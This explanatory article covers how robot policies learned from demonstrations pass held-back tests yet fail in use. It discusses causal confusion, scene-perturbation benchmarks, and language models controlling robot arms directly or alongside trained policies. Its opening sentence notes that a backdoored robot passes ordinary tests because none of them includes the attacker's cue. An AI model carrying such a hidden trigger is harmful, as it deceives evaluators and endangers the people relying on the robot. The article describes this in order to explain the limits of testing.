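A robot with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because none of them includes the attacker's cue. Even without an attacker, a policy learned from demonstrations can pass a test and then fail in use. Engineers usually start with an easy test that doesn't require moving a robot, by checking how well the policy predicts the teacher's actions in demonstrations held back from training. A good score, like a low training loss, reflects performance only in situations the teacher encountered.

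### The brake light

Pomerleau had to guard against causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on the video can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is a result of braking.

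Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames, the driver brakes 50 times for 20 frames each, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong for one frame at the start and one at the end of each braking. That makes 100 errors, so the rule predicts the driver correctly 99% of the time. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and gets 97% of the frames right scores lower. But a car that follows the 99% rule never brakes on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

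Testing the robot on held-back recordings can't reveal this mistake, because the light comes on with the brake in those too. Training on more recordings of the same kind wouldn't fix it either.

De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which one policy also received the car's recent path as input. It was better than a policy without that input at predicting actions held back from training, but it averaged nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). De Haan and colleagues ran their own experiment with the video game Pong, printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy then predicted actions better but scored lower in the game.

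Their remedy is to train one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off, run it with various combinations, and favour the inputs that go with high scores. For the car, that would mean ignoring the dashboard. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of runs, but somebody has to score each run, and the policy needs a safe place to fail. DAgger can help too, because the teacher would label "brake" in frames where the car is rolling towards a pedestrian with the light off. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on one of the two tasks and tens of thousands on the other.

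The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their movements to the camera's position. The paper reports that each case has needed its own fix, apart from the laborious option of consulting the teacher during the robot's runs. Some researchers attribute these failures to the general mismatch between the situations the teacher encounters and those the robot encounters, but whatever the cause, engineers have to run the robot to find them.

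### Changing the scene

Running the robot reveals a shortcut only if the test breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the scene at a time in the simulated LIBERO tasks, where many policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts. The table gives success rates for two policies they tested and for a more recent one, ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* (2026).

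| What changed | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |

Newer policies handle changed conditions better, but how well depends on what changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 96.2% of the time from changed starting poses, but only 60.9% of the time with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects.

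A lower score after a camera change doesn't prove that the policy learned a shortcut, because judging distances from an unfamiliar angle is harder anyway. Two other experiments by Fei and colleagues give stronger evidence of a shortcut. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four sets of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had been to pick up the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. The instruction had always matched the scene in training, so the policy could predict the teacher's actions from the scene alone.

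Real kitchens also change while the robot is working. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. In each pair, one run had no unusual events. The other repeated the same actions until the gripper came near its target, and then the target moved, the camera shifted, an obstacle appeared or something else changed. Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

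The size of that drop can be misleading. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, but it succeeded only 26.1% of the time before the change, which turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. The strongest policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, with 20.8% of its successes becoming failures. Moving the target or its destination did much more damage than changing the lighting usually did. The team also varied how many actions the policies executed between observations, but a gap remained at every setting.

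### A language model in control

Testing can also show whether demonstrations are worth their cost, if the comparison includes a robot that had none. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, made such a comparison on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They put GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that takes text and images, in charge of the arms without any robot-specific or task-specific fine-tuning. It worked in a loop:

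1. Astra receives the instruction, three camera images and the current position of each arm.
2. It names a target position, orientation and gripper opening for one or both arms.
3. Conventional software plans the joint movements and carries them out, or rejects a target that the arm can't reach.
4. Astra receives new images and the distance by which the arm missed its target, then chooses again, up to 100 times.

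Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 public robot policies on the benchmark's leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. These figures are averages, and success rates varied enormously between tasks, as the table shows. Its last column shows the best of the 40 policies on each task.

| Task | Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
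| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Complete an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Complete a set of Mahjong tiles | 0.0% | 90.0% |

Astra often chose the right action in the tasks it failed. In the Mahjong task, it identified the right tile, and in the tower task, it reached for the next block but knocked over the existing ones. Across the benchmark's eight precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, while DM0.5 succeeded 16.75% of the time.

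The comparison wasn't quite even. Besides the official instruction, the language models received a description of each task and its scoring stages, and general advice on operating the robot. Nobody reran the 40 policies with this extra text. It could account for some of Astra's three-point lead, but the text alone isn't enough to do well, since the older GPT-5.5 also received it and succeeded only 0.88% of the time. OpenAI also hasn't published Astra's weights, and Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that its original training included material related to the benchmark.

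Other studies found a similar division. In *Atomic Policy* (2026), Astra pushed blocks around a flat surface with 98.0% success, compared with 86.3% for a system with trained movement skills. On simulated tabletop tasks that needed precise grasps, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the trained system 60%. Astra did especially badly with many-jointed hands. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.96% success on a benchmark for a humanoid with such hands, compared with 60.5% for the best trained policy.

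### One demonstration as a prompt

A language model can also receive a demonstration in its prompt, without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 34 of the RoboDojo tasks, with ten arrangements of the objects for each. The demonstration always showed the same task in a different arrangement, either as camera images with the gripper's position in each or as a written account of the movements. The table compares the results with Astra's earlier attempts at the same 340 cases.

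| Demonstration | 19 tasks Astra had solved at least once | 15 tasks it hadn't solved | All 340 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 of 190 | 0 of 150 | 22.9% |
| Images and positions | 59 of 190 | 2 of 150 | 17.9% |
| Written account | 44 of 190 | 0 of 150 | 12.9% |

With images, 48 cases went from success to failure and 31 went from failure to success. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the images may have done no harm. With written accounts, 52 cases went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the demonstrated arrangement, or that it already understood the tasks and lacked only precision. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

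Zhou and colleagues found that demonstrations can help. On five LIBERO-Plus tasks with ten attempts each, Astra's success rate depended heavily on what the demonstration contained:

| Demonstration | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last images only | 46% |
| Images from the whole video | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Recorded movements and video images | 82% |
| Recorded movements, video images and written steps | 86% |

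In one task, Astra kept trying to grasp a mug from above, but a microwave's open door was in the way. When its prompt included the recorded movements, Astra changed the arm's angle and finished the task.

Demonstrations given as text helped in one study and hurt in the other, so their format doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Perhaps a demonstration is most useful when Astra can already make the movements and only has to choose among them, as with the mug. It may be much less useful for inserting a tube, where the difficulty is in the last few millimetres. In a small pilot, *VICTR* (2026) also found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5 in a system designed to use them. It suggests that Astra might learn more from its own attempts if it is told which ones succeeded.

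Systems built to follow a demonstration learn far more from a single demonstration. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, trained a robot to learn a task from one video of a person. The program first estimates how far through the task the robot is, then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and finally works out the actions that would produce those images. Predicting the images avoids having to translate the person's hand movements directly into gripper movements.

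On new tasks, HOST succeeded 62% of the time and took an average of 29 seconds to learn each skill. The best policy given only a verbal instruction succeeded 17% of the time. Another policy reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations per task, but collecting the demonstrations and retraining took more than four hours per task. Fine-tuning also caused forgetting, with the strongest fine-tuned policy's success on tasks it had already mastered falling to 43%. HOST kept its earlier skills because its weights didn't change.

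Before HOST learned from a single demonstration, Chen and colleagues had already trained it on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, and then on 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings of the same tasks. Kareer and colleagues' experiments with human video also came after extensive training.

### Real arms

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on physical robots as well as in simulation, but stopped the physical trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept 33 of these trials, from 12 tasks, and only one, which involved stacking bowls, was a complete success. The trials are a selected sample, so they don't give a reliable success rate.

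In October, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared models more systematically in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They tested nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks with a real two-armed robot. Each model had 20 attempts per task at each setting and at most 40 actions per attempt. The software limited how far an arm could travel in one action to prevent sudden large movements.

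The best models had mean scores of 45% to 48%, but these scores include credit for partial progress. In one task, for example, a robot earned 25% for each of three objects it put in a safe and the last 25% for closing the lid. It kept the points even if it later undid the work. Complete success was fairly rare, though it varied by task. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their attempts, while no model ever stood both bottles upright. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own, so small differences warrant some caution.

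The stronger models were better at detecting how the real robot differed from an ideal one. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models consistently checked whether they had a bowl by trying to lift it, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding.

The record score doubled every 53.9 days on average between July and October 2026 (95% interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). That is very fast, but a score of 48% can double only once more before it reaches the maximum. Complete success may improve at a different rate from partial progress.

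The 40-action limit lowered the scores, since in most attempts the robot kept making progress until it ran out of actions or made a mistake it couldn't undo. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could also write and run its own control programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

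### Dividing the work

Astra and the trained policies have largely complementary strengths, so combining them might work better than using either alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tests a combination in which π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of movement. Astra reviews the proposal and either lets the robot execute the first 1 to 15 steps or replaces them with a short correction. The table gives success rates on two sets of ten simulated tasks, with five attempts per task.

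| Who controls the robot | RoboDojo subset | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 15.7% | 36% |
| Astra alone | 26% | 98% |
| Both | 48% | 92% |

On the RoboDojo tasks, π0.5 produced 85.6% of the executed steps, so a fairly small number of corrections from Astra tripled its success rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because the success rate for π0.5 alone comes from published results, not from the same 50 attempts. The researchers also chose most of the tasks because π0.5 did badly on them.

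The RoboLab results suggest that the combination helps most when the policy has trained on demonstrations of the tasks and Astra struggles to do them alone. The π0.5 model in the RoboDojo test had trained on such demonstrations, but the one in the RoboLab test had not, and its proposals gave Astra little it could use. RoboLab's tasks were also simpler, mostly picking things up and putting them down with one arm, and Astra could do nearly all of them alone.

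Demonstrations made the biggest difference for hands with fingers. After training on 100 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, π0.5 averaged 44.2 out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Astra alone scored 16.6, and the two together scored 61.6.

### Where to spend the next hour

Different failures need different remedies, so it makes sense to watch the robot fail before paying for one. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions. In about half of the instructions that caused failures, the robot misunderstood which place or object a phrase such as "the middle bowl" referred to. In about a quarter it mistook one object for another, and in 5% to 7% it abandoned the task after the first step. In the remaining 22% to 23%, it went to the right place but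 moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force.

A person can correct errors of distance or force with a single sentence. If someone writes "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", a language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time, and the software adds that movement to the policy's commands. After the team moved the base of a real arm, its success at picking up and placing familiar objects fell to 10 out of 30 attempts in each of two tests. One sentence for each run of ten attempts raised it to 30 out of 30 in both. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 because the robot never got past the first step. A fixed correction can also cause failures if the error varies between attempts. In one simulated task, it fixed 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures.

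Together with the earlier results on corrections and varied demonstrations, this suggests a rule:

| What goes wrong | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The robot chooses the wrong object or misreads the instruction | A general model that checks or replaces the policy's choices |
| It misses by about the same amount every time | A one-sentence correction |
| It makes varied mistakes and can't recover from them | Interventions during its own attempts, or scored practice as in RECAP |
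| It can't make the movement, as with tight insertions or finger work | Demonstrations of that task |
| It works only in the scene where people recorded the demonstrations | Demonstrations in other scenes |

When a general model and a trained policy could both do the job, the choice depends on how often the robot will repeat it. In tests by Leet and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at its high setting cost $1.22 for each completed part of a task and finished 35.5 parts an hour. A job with four such parts would cost about $4.90 and take about seven minutes. Two hours of demonstrations at Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour would cost $2,000, or about as much as 410 runs of that job, not counting the cost of training and running the policy. A family that wants its attic cleared once would do better with the general model. A factory that repeats a four-part job 400 times a day would recover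 the price of the demonstrations in about a day, provided that two hours of them are enough. If the general model's price halves, the break-even point rises to about 820 runs.
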